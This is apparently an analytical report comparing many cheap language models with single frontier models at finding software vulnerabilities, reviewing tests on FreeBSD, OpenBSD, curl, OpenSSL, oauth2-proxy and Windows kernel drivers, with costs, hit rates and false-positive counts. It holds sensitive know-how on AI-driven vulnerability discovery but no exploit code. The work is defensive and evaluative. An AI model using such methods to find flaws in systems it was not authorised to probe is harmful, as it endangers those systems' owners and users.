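A week after Anthropic's announcement, AISLE tested whether a cheap model could find flaws without anyone choosing the code for it. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes nano-analyzer, a scanner of about 1,700 lines that examines a program one file at a time. A small model first writes a briefing on the file, noting where outside data enters and which areas of memory have a fixed size. In a second call, the model uses the briefing to look for vulnerabilities. It then reviews each suspected flaw several times and can search the rest of the program for code that would make the flaw harmless. The scanner never runs the program, so it cannot confirm a flaw by causing a crash.

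AISLE ran it with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, on about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, which took ten hours. The whole weekend's work, including the OpenBSD kernel and tests of six models, cost under $100. That is less than a third of a cent per FreeBSD file, so scanning about 7,000 files would cost as much as an average Mythos run on OpenBSD.

Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the scanner's own review. AISLE ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 more closely, with help from AI coding assistants. Some were real, though Fort doesn't say how many. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed a bug in the same part of the system as Anthropic's flaw, and the security team began investigating a memory error about 26 years old.

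These finds are better evidence for Fort's thesis than the first test, because nobody had pointed the model to the bugs. They do not show what share of FreeBSD's flaws the scanner found, or how many of the hundreds of other reports were correct.

AISLE also tested the scanner on the file with Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw. Six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and wrongly reported it in only one of 18 runs on the patched file. The repeated review seems to have removed most of the false alarms from the earlier test, though AISLE counted only reports of this flaw, not other false positives in the file.

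The scanner did worse on flaws that AISLE's full system had already found in OpenSSL. It reliably detected only a handful of them, and some were not found by any model. GPT-5.4 nano found one of the easier ones in one of three runs. Fort wrote that such a simple scanner would probably miss most of AISLE's OpenSSL finds, and his article does not report that it detected the hard OpenBSD flaw.

### Thirty reports and one real defect

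In *System Over Model, Tested*, the blogger clearbluejar reran nano-analyzer on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the flaw Anthropic reported. The blogger used two open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. Clearbluejar sells a course on this kind of work.

With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner flagged 157 possible flaws and kept 30 after its review. Clearbluejar read all 30 and found one real defect, unrelated to the flaw Anthropic had described. The scanner missed that flaw because Gemma's analysis described a length check that wasn't in the code.

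When clearbluejar scanned the file again, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 runs. Its first run, which on its own would have suggested that the model was too weak, was therefore the only failure in 18. With the other model, GPT-OSS-20b, the scanner detected the flaw but discarded it because only one of three reviews judged it valid. In repeated reviews, the scanner kept the flaw 11 times out of 14.

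Repeated runs caught the missed flaw but did not solve the problem of false positives. At a rate of 30 reports per 50 files, scanning the whole FreeBSD kernel would produce about 21,000 reports. AISLE's own scan left hundreds, perhaps because it used a different model and because most kernel files have less contact with the network than these 50.

Clearbluejar then added a stage in which the same model had to trace each suspected flaw back to a point where an attacker could supply the data. This cut Gemma's 30 reports to five. Anthropic's flaw had not been among the 30, so clearbluejar ran the filter on it separately, and it passed all five times. The five remaining reports still needed checking by hand, but a maintainer is much more likely to read five reports than 30.

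### How much the tester gave away

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) objected that AISLE's first test had isolated the flawed code before asking the models to find the flaw. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, compared this with companies showing, after Heartbleed became public, that their tools could find it too. It argued that such demonstrations mean little unless we also know how many false positives came with the flaw and whether the method works on other flaws.

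Semgrep ran five models eight times each on the whole file containing each flaw, and again on just the flawed function. With the whole file, the models gave the right function as their main finding in only two of 40 runs for FreeBSD and one of 40 for OpenBSD. They did much better with just the function. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the FreeBSD overflow in all 24 of their runs. For OpenBSD, four of the 40 runs contained every part of the explanation, but one of those four concluded that the code was safe.

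Semgrep's summary, that no model found either flaw when given the whole file, is a little harsh. Opus 4.6 named the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight runs, though only after reporting something else, so someone who followed up every finding might still have found the flaw. A full score also required the exact size of the overflow or the 400-byte limit behind it, and no model gave either, even when shown only the function.

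Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports much better results with two of the same models. Vidoc, which also sells a tool for finding flaws, had each model divide the file into parts and then started a separate run for every part. One of the FreeBSD file's 42 parts was the flawed function.

The table shows how often a run reported the right flaw. For Semgrep, this includes runs whose main finding named the right function and at least part of the cause, while Vidoc counted only runs that identified the cause exactly.

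| What the model received | Opus 4.6, FreeBSD | Opus 4.6, OpenBSD | GPT-5.4, FreeBSD | GPT-5.4, OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file (Semgrep) | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Whole file, one part per run (Vidoc) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Only the flawed function (Semgrep) | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Opus 4.6 went from finding the OpenBSD flaw in none of eight runs to all three, apparently because the scaffold made it examine every part of the file. This supports Fort's view that the system around a model can matter as much as the model. But GPT-5.4 failed on the same flaw when run in Vidoc's scaffold, so the choice of model mattered too. Neither model is small, and both fell short on two other flaws Anthropic had reported, one in FFmpeg and one in the encryption library wolfSSL.

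Vidoc knew which files contained the flaws, and it does not report how many false positives came from the parts of those files without flaws. Each file cost less than $30 to scan, but at $30 a file, scanning the whole FreeBSD kernel would cost about $1 million. A search without that knowledge would therefore need a cheaper way to choose which files to scan, such as Anthropic's ratings.

Niels Provos, who added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998, also tried to find the flaw with public models. He describes on the APNIC blog how a scaffold he built found it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. He then guided Opus 4.6 to confirm that the flaw could crash a real system. Provos knew where to look, so a later find is more informative. With the open-weight model GLM 5.1, the scaffold found an unknown, 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library. However, GLM 5.1 is a large model, and a smaller one that Provos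 tried could not run the scaffold.

In May, David and Gervais of University College London ran a more controlled test, described in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026). They gave three models the files containing six flaws that the researchers had linked to Mythos. Each model had three attempts per flaw, with the same tools and no hints about the cause. GPT-5.5 succeeded in five of 18 attempts. The model listed as Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once, but its identifier belongs to the much older Claude Opus 4. Kimi K2 never succeeded, although it reported more suspected flaws than either of the others.

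Kimi K2 had found the FreeBSD flaw in AISLE's first test, when it was shown only the relevant function, but missed it in all three attempts when given the whole files. No model found the hard OpenBSD flaw or the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw involving 65,536 slices. David and Gervais observed that the models tended to settle quickly on another plausible mistake in the file.

### What repetition can buy

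When the scanner ran again, it found the vulnerability it had missed in Clearbluejar's test. The security company Hacktron argued that small models are therefore the better purchase for most software, because a defender can run them many times for the price of one large-model run. Hacktron sells scans based on this approach.

It tested eight models on oauth2-proxy, a program that checks whether visitors to a website have logged in. A researcher had used Claude to find two zero-days in it. One let a visitor pose as an automatic health check. The program responded "OK", and another server treated this as proof that the visitor had logged in.

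The table gives Hacktron's results for this flaw with seven of the models. The number of runs needed for a 90% chance of at least one success is the n at which 1 − (1 − p)^n reaches 90%, where p is the model's success rate.

| Model | Runs that found the flaw | Cost per run | Runs needed | Total cost | Suspected flaws to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 7 | $79 | 1 | $79 | 260 |
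| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 8 | $55 | 2 | $110 | 780 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 10 | $12 | 2 | $24 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7 of 10 | $10 | 2 | $20 | 980 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1 of 10 | $2.80 | 22 | $62 | 1,700 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9 of 10 | $3.70 | 1 | $3.70 | 264 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 10 | $7.30 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

GPT-5.4 nano found the flaw once in ten runs. If its chance of finding the flaw in a single run, p, is really 0.1, 20 runs have an 88% chance of finding it and cost $56, less than one run of Opus 4.6. But a single success in ten runs is weak evidence about p. A model with a p of 0.01 would also succeed at least once in ten runs nearly 10% of the time, and 20 runs of that model would have only an 18% chance of finding the flaw.

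Claude Haiku 4.5 is harder to judge because its ten failures are consistent with either a small p or a p of zero. If its p is 0.05, it would fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, and 45 runs costing about $330 would have a 90% chance of finding the flaw. If its p is zero, no number of runs would be enough.

The last column counts suspected flaws before Hacktron's final checks, including repeats from different runs. GPT-5.4 nano looks much less attractive by this measure than by price, since its 22 runs produce more than six times as many suspected flaws as one run of Opus 4.6. Hacktron measured only how often the models detected the two known flaws. It also found that large models were more accurate at checking complicated reports.

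Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was cheap but did better than most of the large models, so price is a poor guide to how well a model does a particular task. Hacktron suspected that it had unintentionally tuned its prompts to this model, which it often used during development.

The runs also differed in what the models were told. Hacktron compared a successful prompt with an unsuccessful one, and only the successful one explained that oauth2-proxy could work alongside another server. Without this fact, the health check looks harmless. Rerunning the same prompt does not supply it, but a better prompt might help every model.

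Hacktron accepted that browsers and kernels may need a model as strong as Mythos, and limited its claim to the 99% of applications it considers simpler.

### Firefox after two Claude models

Firefox is the kind of complex program that Hacktron set aside. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 and credited Mythos with finding 271 of them. Opus 4.6 had earlier found the 112 Firefox bugs that Anthropic sent to Mozilla.

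Mythos therefore found more than twice as many, even though Opus 4.6 had already had the chance to find the easier ones. But the two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 112 were bugs of any kind and the size of each search is unknown. Hacktron guessed that finding the 271 had cost at least $100,000 in tokens. Nobody has published a test that gives both models the same budget on the same version of Firefox, which would show whether repeated runs of Opus 4.6 could have made up the difference. Anthropic did report that Mythos was far better at turning Firefox flaws into working exploits.

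According to Hacktron, Mozilla's Bobby Holley said an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs. If so, Mythos greatly increased the amount of expert-level searching but did not find a new kind of flaw. This doesn't settle whether cheaper models could have found the same bugs.

### AISLE's record in OpenSSL and FreeBSD

AISLE's best evidence comes from its full system, which is much more elaborate than nano-analyzer. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts 23 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL disclosed in three security releases between September 2025 and April 2026. OpenSSL credited AISLE with 20 of them, including all 12 in the January release. Some had been in the code for more than 25 years, despite testing by OSS-Fuzz and the scrutiny that followed Heartbleed.

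In the April release, OpenSSL credited AISLE with finding five flaws and Anthropic with finding one. The flaw Anthropic found was one of AISLE's five, and AISLE had reported it 63 days earlier. This is a rediscovery, but one shared flaw is far too little evidence to estimate how much the two systems' findings overlap.

FreeBSD credited AISLE and Anthropic with three vulnerabilities each in the period that Fort compared. AISLE found its three after FreeBSD had patched Anthropic's best-known one, which shows that Mythos had left flaws for others to find. But the tally counts a flaw that lets a stranger take over a machine the same as a minor one, and it leaves out flaws that either company had reported but maintainers had not yet disclosed.

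Fort accepts that Mythos is almost certainly more powerful in general and does not claim that AISLE matches it at building exploits. His claim is about finding flaws, and the public record supports it for some programs. The record is weaker evidence that small models can match Mythos, because AISLE uses a range of models, including Anthropic's, and does not say which models found which flaws.

### One flaw in curl, then many more

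The result most often cited against Mythos comes from the maintainer of curl, a program that transfers data for billions of devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), which he published in May 2026, describes a scan of about 178,000 lines that someone with access to Mythos ran for him. The scan's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of checking, curl's security team judged that three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. The report also listed about 20 other bugs, with barely any false positives among them.

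Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing. But he also pointed out that other AI tools had examined curl first, when bugs were easier to find. AISLE's system and two others had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more CVEs. Mythos may therefore have found little because few bugs remained that any tool could find.

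The June release of curl contradicts that explanation. It fixed 18 vulnerabilities, which Stenberg called a record for a single release. AISLE (2026) had found six of them, including one from 2001. Three of the six were memory errors, although the Mythos report had listed no memory-safety vulnerabilities.

For the second comparison, Stenberg this time published the other tools' results first. According to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), he wrote on 24 August that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's security tool also listed no issues. AISLE then submitted 29 reports. Curl's team assigned CVEs to six, all of low severity, and rejected one as a false positive.

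| curl release in 2026 | CVEs | Credited to AISLE |
|---|---|---|
| June | 18 | 6 |
| September | 10 | 6 |
| October | 24 | 18 |

The October figures come from AISLE, which audited curl at the request of its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg. A week before that release, Stenberg had announced 22 vulnerabilities in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026). One was rated high severity, a rating the curl project had given only twice since 2021.

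Curl shows that software can still have many flaws when AI systems stop finding them. In August two leading AI systems had nothing more to report, but within two months the project had published more than 30 new CVEs. Mythos, at least as Stenberg had used it, had found few of the remaining flaws, but AISLE's system found more of them.

It is less clear why AISLE did better. Its staff had worked on curl since 2025 and knew its code, while the first Mythos scan was a single analysis by a third party. AISLE had also improved its system in late summer, and Stenberg credited its "team of skilled humans" as well as its software. AISLE may also have spent more on the search, but neither company has published what its curl scans cost.

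AISLE also has a stake in how people interpret these results. The curl project uses AISLE's product, and AISLE advertises the audit as a customer story. The AI company Cohere bought AISLE in November 2026. But curl's own team decided which reports were real, so the counts are more reliable than a company's claims about itself.

The curl results are good evidence that a specialised system can find flaws that a frontier model misses in an ordinary scan. They do not test Fort's argument for using many cheap models, because AISLE's system may have used strong models too. A fair test would give a strong model and a cheap one the same scaffold, code and budget, then compare the flaws each found.

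## Measured comparisons of many cheap models with one strong model

Between July and November 2026, several research groups published larger tests, with more flaws, more models and repeated runs. In some, a cheap model found as much as an expensive one, while in another the strongest model found six times as many bugs as the best open-weight model. The results depend heavily on how much help the models got and what kind of software they searched.

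### Ninety-five flaws in files chosen beforehand

AISLE tested whether cheap models could find flaws that its own system had already discovered. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) used 95 CVEs from eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL, curl and the Apache web server. For each CVE, the scanner received one to seven files, typically about 900 lines in total. These always included the flawed file, but the scanner received no description of the flaw.

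The scaffold was based on nano-analyzer, AISLE's simple public scanner. It ran ten small models, five of them open-weight. For each flaw, every model made four passes over the files. A larger model then judged the reports and counted one as a success only if it described the same faulty code, cause, attack and harm as the CVE.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws in its four passes, and the weakest, Mistral Small 4, found 38. All ten models together found 84 in forty passes. In these passes, a model first wrote a short briefing on the code, and another forty passes without the briefing added only one flaw to the total.

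Twelve passes spread across three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes of Luna found 65 for $128. The cheaper models found slightly more flaws for about half the money, but they made three times as many passes. When Simecek and colleagues kept the number of passes at four, one pass from each of the four best models found 68 flaws on average, against 65 for four passes of Luna. Variety alone therefore added about three flaws, although the researchers had chosen the four models after seeing which ones did best.

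Repeated passes helped every model, but less than they would have if all the flaws had been equally hard to find. An average pass found about 36% of the flaws. Four independent passes at that rate would find 83% of equally hard flaws, but the models averaged only 53%. Much of the extra effort went into finding the easier flaws again. All eighty passes missed the same ten of the 95 flaws. If each pass had a 4% chance of finding a given flaw, all eighty would miss it less than 4% of the time, so the chance per pass was probably below 4% for most of the ten.

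The programming language made a large difference. Together, the models found all 24 flaws in JavaScript code and 24 of the 26 in PHP. The typical model found 81% of the JavaScript flaws but only 31% of those in C, the language of most operating systems and encryption libraries. Nine of the 11 flaws that all ten models missed in the passes with a briefing were in C. The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared only flaws in logins and permissions. They suggest that in a web program, a single file often shows where untrusted data enters, while a C flaw may depend on steps in many functions.

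No frontier model searched for the flaws, so the test cannot show whether ten cheap models match one. The choice of flaws also favours the cheap models, because the test included only flaws that AISLE's system had found. Since the CVEs were public, some models may have learned about them in training. Every set of files contained a real flaw, so the test cannot measure how often the models would report flaws in safe code. The models produced three or four different reports for each flaw they rediscovered, and nobody checked whether the other reports were correct.

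### Judging one suspicious place at a time

*The History Is the Detector*, the IBM study that scanned the image library Pillow ten times with GPT-5 mini, did include frontier models. The task was even narrower than AISLE's. The scaffold used rules derived from old patches to select 8,115 places where a known kind of mistake might occur, and the model only had to decide whether each one was unsafe.

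One run of GPT-5 mini reported 78% of the places that GPT-5.5 reported. Two runs of GPT-5 mini agreed about as much, at 79%. Ten runs of GPT-5 mini together covered 97% to 99% of what GPT-5.5 and two other newer models each reported in a single run, and missed at most four findings from each.

A run of GPT-5 mini cost about $161 and a run of GPT-5.5 about $900. The ten GPT-5 mini runs together found almost everything the single GPT-5.5 run did, but they cost about $1,610, nearly twice as much. A defender could have bought five GPT-5 mini runs for $900. Five runs found most of what all ten did, so they would probably have found most of what GPT-5.5 did too.

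But the researchers did not confirm how many of the places flagged by either model were actually unsafe. A model can also cover another model's reports by flagging too much. One that flagged all 8,115 places would cover everything GPT-5.5 reported. GPT-5 mini was much more selective, flagging 243 places (3%) across its ten runs, but that is still almost twice as many as GPT-5.5's 127.

Five of the places contained vulnerabilities that Pillow's developers later disclosed. A typical run of GPT-5 mini reported one of them, and the ten runs together reported four. This is good evidence that repeated runs can find real flaws, but five cases are too few to show whether the same money would have been better spent on a stronger model.

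### What guidance did for an open-weight model

In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, Momeu and Sen (2026) gave the models a whole library to search and varied the instructions. Rust is a programming language whose compiler prevents most memory errors, but many Rust programs use older C libraries through a layer of code called a binding. If the binding's author misunderstands one of the C library's rules, an ordinary Rust program can corrupt memory without a compiler warning.

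The researchers compared Claude Opus 5.5 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, on the git2 binding. They ran each combination of model and instructions three times. The full guidance listed the kinds of defect to look for, set rules for evidence, and required 25 good findings before an audit was finished. Another version contained little more than the 25-finding target. The table includes only defects that nobody had reported publicly, because the models could read the project's list of known problems.

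| Model and guidance | Defects in each audit | Different defects in all three | Cost of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, none | 15, 19, 28 | 32 | $28 |
| Opus 5.5, full | 12, 18, 16 | 26 | $31 |
| DeepSeek, none | 18, 0, 14 | 23 | $3 |
| DeepSeek, target only | 30, 30, 22 | 38 | $9 |
| DeepSeek, full | 14, 20, 18 | 25 | $9 |

With full guidance, Opus and DeepSeek found almost the same number of defects, and DeepSeek cost about a quarter as much per defect. However, the gap closed mainly because Opus found fewer defects with the guidance than without it. The full guidance mainly improved the evidence, raising the share of reports that met the researchers' standards from 51% to 81% for Opus and from 31% to 74% for DeepSeek.

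The target had a larger effect on the number of defects found. With the target alone, DeepSeek found more than Opus did under either set of instructions, at about a third of the cost, though only 35% of its reports met the standards. Without a target, DeepSeek sometimes gave up early. One of its audits stopped after nine minutes, having only restated known problems. Some of the difference between the two models therefore came from persistence, which an instruction can increase, rather than skill.

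With full guidance, DeepSeek found 25 defects and Opus found 26, including 18 that both found. Applying capture-recapture, a method used to estimate the number of fish in a lake, to this overlap would give a total of about 36 defects. That estimate is too low, because all the audits in the study together found 51, and there may be more. One would expect an underestimate if some defects are much harder to find than others.

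Momeu and Sen also tested a second binding, aws-lc-rs, in which earlier audits had found few defects. Both models found the same memory error in all three of their audits and nothing else important. DeepSeek's audits cost between $1.37 and $2.15, while Opus's cost between $18 and $27.

These results come from two libraries, and the researchers had developed their guidance on one of them, git2. Many of the defects would also be useless to an attacker, since they do harm only if someone writes a program that uses the binding in a particular way. The reports were very reliable, though, as another model, Claude Fable 5.2, judged only one of 838 to be false.

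### Twenty-four models on one web service

In October 2026, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* compared 24 combinations of a model and the software that ran it. Each combination searched about 150 files of a program that passes requests to AI services, and did so twice. The program's flaws were not public at the time, so no model could have memorised them. After a review that included attempts to trigger the flaws, the researchers counted 265 distinct flaws.

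The most successful model, the open-weight GLM-5.3, found 160 of the 265 flaws (60%) in its two runs, so a defender who relied on it alone would have missed 105. Only one model found each of 38 flaws (14%). At least two models found each of the other 227, so the group would still have found most of the flaws without any one model.

The study compares a model's two runs by their Jaccard overlap, the share of all the flaws they found that appeared in both. GLM-5.3's two runs averaged 121 flaws and found 160 distinct flaws between them, so 82 must have appeared in both. That gives an overlap of 82/160, or 0.51.

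A model's price poorly predicted how much it would find. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the two runs. The last column gives the share of each model's reports that reviewers rejected or could not confirm.

| Model | Flaws per run | Approximate cost per run | Rejected or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121 | $105 | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 106 | $12 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | $83 | 6% |
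| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94 | $5 | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87 | $108 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77 | $103 | 16% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21 | $0.22 | 21% |

GPT-5.6 Luna found slightly more flaws than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, at about a seventh of the cost. It also found more flaws that were rated critical or high in the review. Both models ran in the same software with the same effort setting, which makes the comparison fairly clean. One run of Luna was enough to match Sol on this program, so a defender would not have needed a crowd of cheap models.

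The result agrees with HoF-Bench, since the target was a web service written in TypeScript, which is closely related to JavaScript. It may not extend to C. The scaffold also helped by choosing suspicious files for the models to examine. In a separate experiment, the small model Gemma went from 13 flaws per run to 25.5 when given better instructions and a map of how the program's functions call each other, while GPT-5.5 found 80 with or without them. The researchers ran 15 of the 24 models in the same software and the other nine in four other programs, so a small difference between two models may come from the software.

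Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested models on a single kind of flaw, in which a user can see somebody else's records by changing an identifier in a request. It used four codebases in which people had confirmed 144 such flaws. Claude Opus 5 found 38% of them for $22, and GPT-5.6 Luna found 35% for about $3. Claude Mythos found 14%, a smaller share than 14 of the other 16 configurations did.

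This does not show that Mythos is a weak searcher in general, because Mythos ran only inside an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored it by a different method from the others. The scaffold, meaning the software around the model, also made a large difference in this test. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws in the best of three scaffolds as in the worst. Semgrep sells its own scaffold, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

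The IBM study supports it, though, with a test on C code. *The History Is the Detector* ran several systems on an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL and counted how many of 64 later CVEs each one found. IBM's scaffold with GPT-5 mini found 33. An OpenAI scanner with GPT-5.5 found 22, and two other scaffolds, both running Claude Opus 4.8, found 15 and 3. A small model in a specialised scaffold beat stronger models in more general ones. But the systems ran on their default settings rather than equal budgets, and IBM's also reported more suspected flaws than the others. Every system missed the same 21 CVEs, although four of those were in files that none of them could read.

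### Windows without hints

In the hardest of these tests, the models had no source code. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced DeepBinary, a test that uses 12 parts of the Windows kernel. A model receives one part as machine code, along with a tool that translates the code into a more readable form and a tool that shows what the kernel is doing. It is given the file's name and must find every bug that can crash the system, without hints about where to look or what kind of mistake to expect.

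Each of seven models made one attempt at each of the 12 targets and could write up to three million tokens each time. For each bug, the model had to write a program that crashed Windows. The researchers reran these programs on fresh copies of Windows, then used GPT-6 Sol to check the explanations and remove duplicates. People reviewed the results and corrected ten verdicts.

| Model | Bugs | Found in the last third of the budget | Total cost | Cost per bug |
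|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | 43 | $4,318 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | 14 | $9,788 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | 1 | $4,120 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 2 | $208 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 8 | $2,478 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | 13 | 5 | $5,020 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 0 | $92 | $23 |

Here Sol, the strongest model, found 116 bugs. GLM 5.3, which had found the most flaws in the web service, found 13, and GPT-6 Luna, a newer version of the cheap model that did well on web code, found four. Success on narrower tasks was therefore a poor predictor of how well a model would do without hints.

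Sol also kept finding bugs for longer. It found almost twice as many in the last third of its budget as in the middle third. Grok kept submitting reports at the same rate, but 11 of its last 12 were invalid or duplicates. With more time, Grok and DeepSeek would probably have found few additional bugs, while Sol might have found many.

Much of Sol's lead came from three drivers that read disks and disk images, where it found 99 bugs and Opus found 39. In the other nine targets, Sol and Opus found 17 each, and DeepSeek found eight. For a defender who cared mainly about those nine, Sol's lead over DeepSeek would be about two to one rather than six to one.

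### The same comparison at equal cost

DeepSeek found 19 bugs for $208. Sol's first 51 bugs cost about $29 each, so $208 would have bought about seven at that rate. DeepSeek was clearly the better choice for a defender with a few hundred dollars.

The defender could have bought one full set of attempts by Sol or about 20 by DeepSeek for $4,318. No one has tried running 20 sets with DeepSeek. It would need to find 97 more bugs to match Sol, so the 19 additional sets would have to add an average of about five bugs each that the earlier sets had missed.

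Results from other studies suggest that this would be difficult. In the October study of 24 models, a second run added 10% to 50% to what the first had found. If DeepSeek's second set of attempts did the same, and each further doubling of the number of sets added that same number of bugs, as happens with fuzzing machines, 20 sets would find roughly 27 to 60 bugs. Even if the second set repeated none of the first set's bugs, this rule would predict only about 100. The rule may not hold for this task, however, and DeepSeek's three unguided audits of git2 overlapped much less than the runs in the October study did.

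DeepSeek compares better with Sol if only serious bugs count. Nine of its 19 bugs could let an attacker take control of the machine or gain extra privileges, compared with 24 of Sol's 116. Under the same assumptions, 20 sets of DeepSeek attempts would find about 13 to 28 such bugs. At the upper end, DeepSeek would match Sol's total, though not necessarily with the same bugs.

### Who else found Sol's bugs

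Kim and colleagues report the overlap between models only for bugs that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later. Microsoft probably did not know about these bugs, or at least had not fixed them. The seven models together found 70 of them, and Sol found 46. Only 16 of the 70 were found by more than one model, so Sol found at least 30 that none of the other six did.

The other six models also found 24 bugs that Sol missed. In total they found at most 40 different unrepaired bugs, fewer than Sol, although together they cost five times as much to run. This group is not a fair example of a cheap crowd, because most of the money went to Opus, GLM and Grok, which each cost more per bug than Sol.

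Running the strong model repeatedly found more bugs than adding weaker models. The researchers ran Sol ten more times on all 12 targets, with a smaller budget each time and sometimes with different tools. These runs cost $27,500 and, together with part of Sol's original run, found 125 different unrepaired bugs. The seven-model comparison had cost $26,000 and found 70, including 21 that the Sol runs missed.

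The seven models together found only a small part of the vulnerabilities in these targets. Microsoft repaired at least 228 over the following nine months. Only 58 of those repairs blocked bugs that the seven models had found, and 37 of the 58 blocked bugs found by Sol. An attacker using another method could have had many flaws left to exploit.

The records also show that for 77 of the 110 reports of unrepaired bugs, another model had examined the same function by the same stage of its own search but never reported a bug there. In one case, all six other models, including Sol, had opened the function early in their searches, but only GLM 5.3 eventually reported the flaw.

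The models often looked at a function containing a bug and failed to find it. GLM looked at 113 of the 154 functions in which some model found a bug, but reported bugs in only 13. Opus looked at 90 and reported bugs in 52. The Heartbleed case offers no such evidence, because OpenSSL had no record of who read the faulty lines.

A model that reported nothing may still have detected the flaw, because it also had to make Windows crash. GLM and Sol each ran about 13,000 experiments, but GLM's caused 76 crashes and Sol's caused 431. A weaker model might therefore detect more bugs than it can prove. If so, a scaffold that passed the weaker model's unproven findings to a stronger model for testing could recover some of them.

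DeepBinary has some weaknesses as a comparison. Each model made only one attempt per target, so luck may explain some of the smaller differences. Luck is unlikely to explain Sol's lead, since the number of bugs it found varied by at most 21% when the researchers repeated its runs with the same tools. OpenAI supported the work with a grant, and an OpenAI model judged the reports. But when the researchers tested the judge on 108 reports with known answers, it made no mistakes about which bugs were real or duplicates, and Claude Opus 5 agreed with it almost every time.

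Strong models have continued to improve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded at 63% of the easier tasks in a test on real software and hardware, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks of medium difficulty, success rose from 15% to 30%. If the easier tasks were all equally hard, seven independent attempts at each by the older model would be enough to match the newer model's rate. But if the older model could solve only 14% of them and had no chance at the rest, more attempts would not help.

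### Whether models make the same mistakes

A mixed group of models is useful only if its members miss different flaws. Outside security, there is good evidence that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This was more common if they came from the same developer or shared an architecture. It was also more common among accurate models, so the mistakes of a group of better models may be less varied.

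*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of 568 events by three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models usually made errors on the same questions and in the same direction. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Shared errors directly spoil a group's forecast because the forecast is an average, whereas a group searching for flaws needs only one member to succeed. Two models that agree about most of a program can also each find a few flaws that the other misses.

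On HoF-Bench, 11 flaws were missed by all ten models and 21 were found by all ten. If the models had succeeded or failed independently on each flaw, at the rates each of them achieved, there would almost certainly have been no flaw that all ten missed, and probably none that all ten found. The models therefore tended to succeed and fail on the same flaws. They shared a scaffold and similar prompts, so some of this agreement may come from the setup rather than the models.

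Even models from different companies therefore shouldn't be assumed to be independent, though their overlap is far from complete. Simecek and colleagues cite an earlier AISLE study in which repeated runs of the strongest single model cost about $41 to reach a set level of reliability, while a mixture of cheap models reached the same level for less than $1. A defender with a small budget would do better to spend it on several different cheap models than on many runs of a single model, at least for flaws of the kind AISLE tested.

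### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies directly compares many cheap runs with one strong run at equal total cost, on software with unknown flaws and without hints. HoF-Bench had many cheap runs but no frontier model, and its flaws were already public. The Pillow scans included strong models but did not confirm the findings. The October study had unknown flaws and real prices, but only two runs of each model. DeepBinary had a strong model, unknown flaws and no hints, but it ran each cheap model only once per target. The audits of git2 came closest, with three runs of each model, but they covered a single library and mostly a special kind of defect.

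Cheap and strong models could in principle be compared on equal budgets. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, DARPA, the American defence research agency, gave each of seven teams $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of access to language models. According to *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), the teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching for and repairing flaws in 53 projects without human help. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* reports that they found most of the flaws the organisers had planted, as well as 18 real ones. But each team built its own system around models of its choice, so the contest compared teams of engineers more than it compared cheap models with strong ones.

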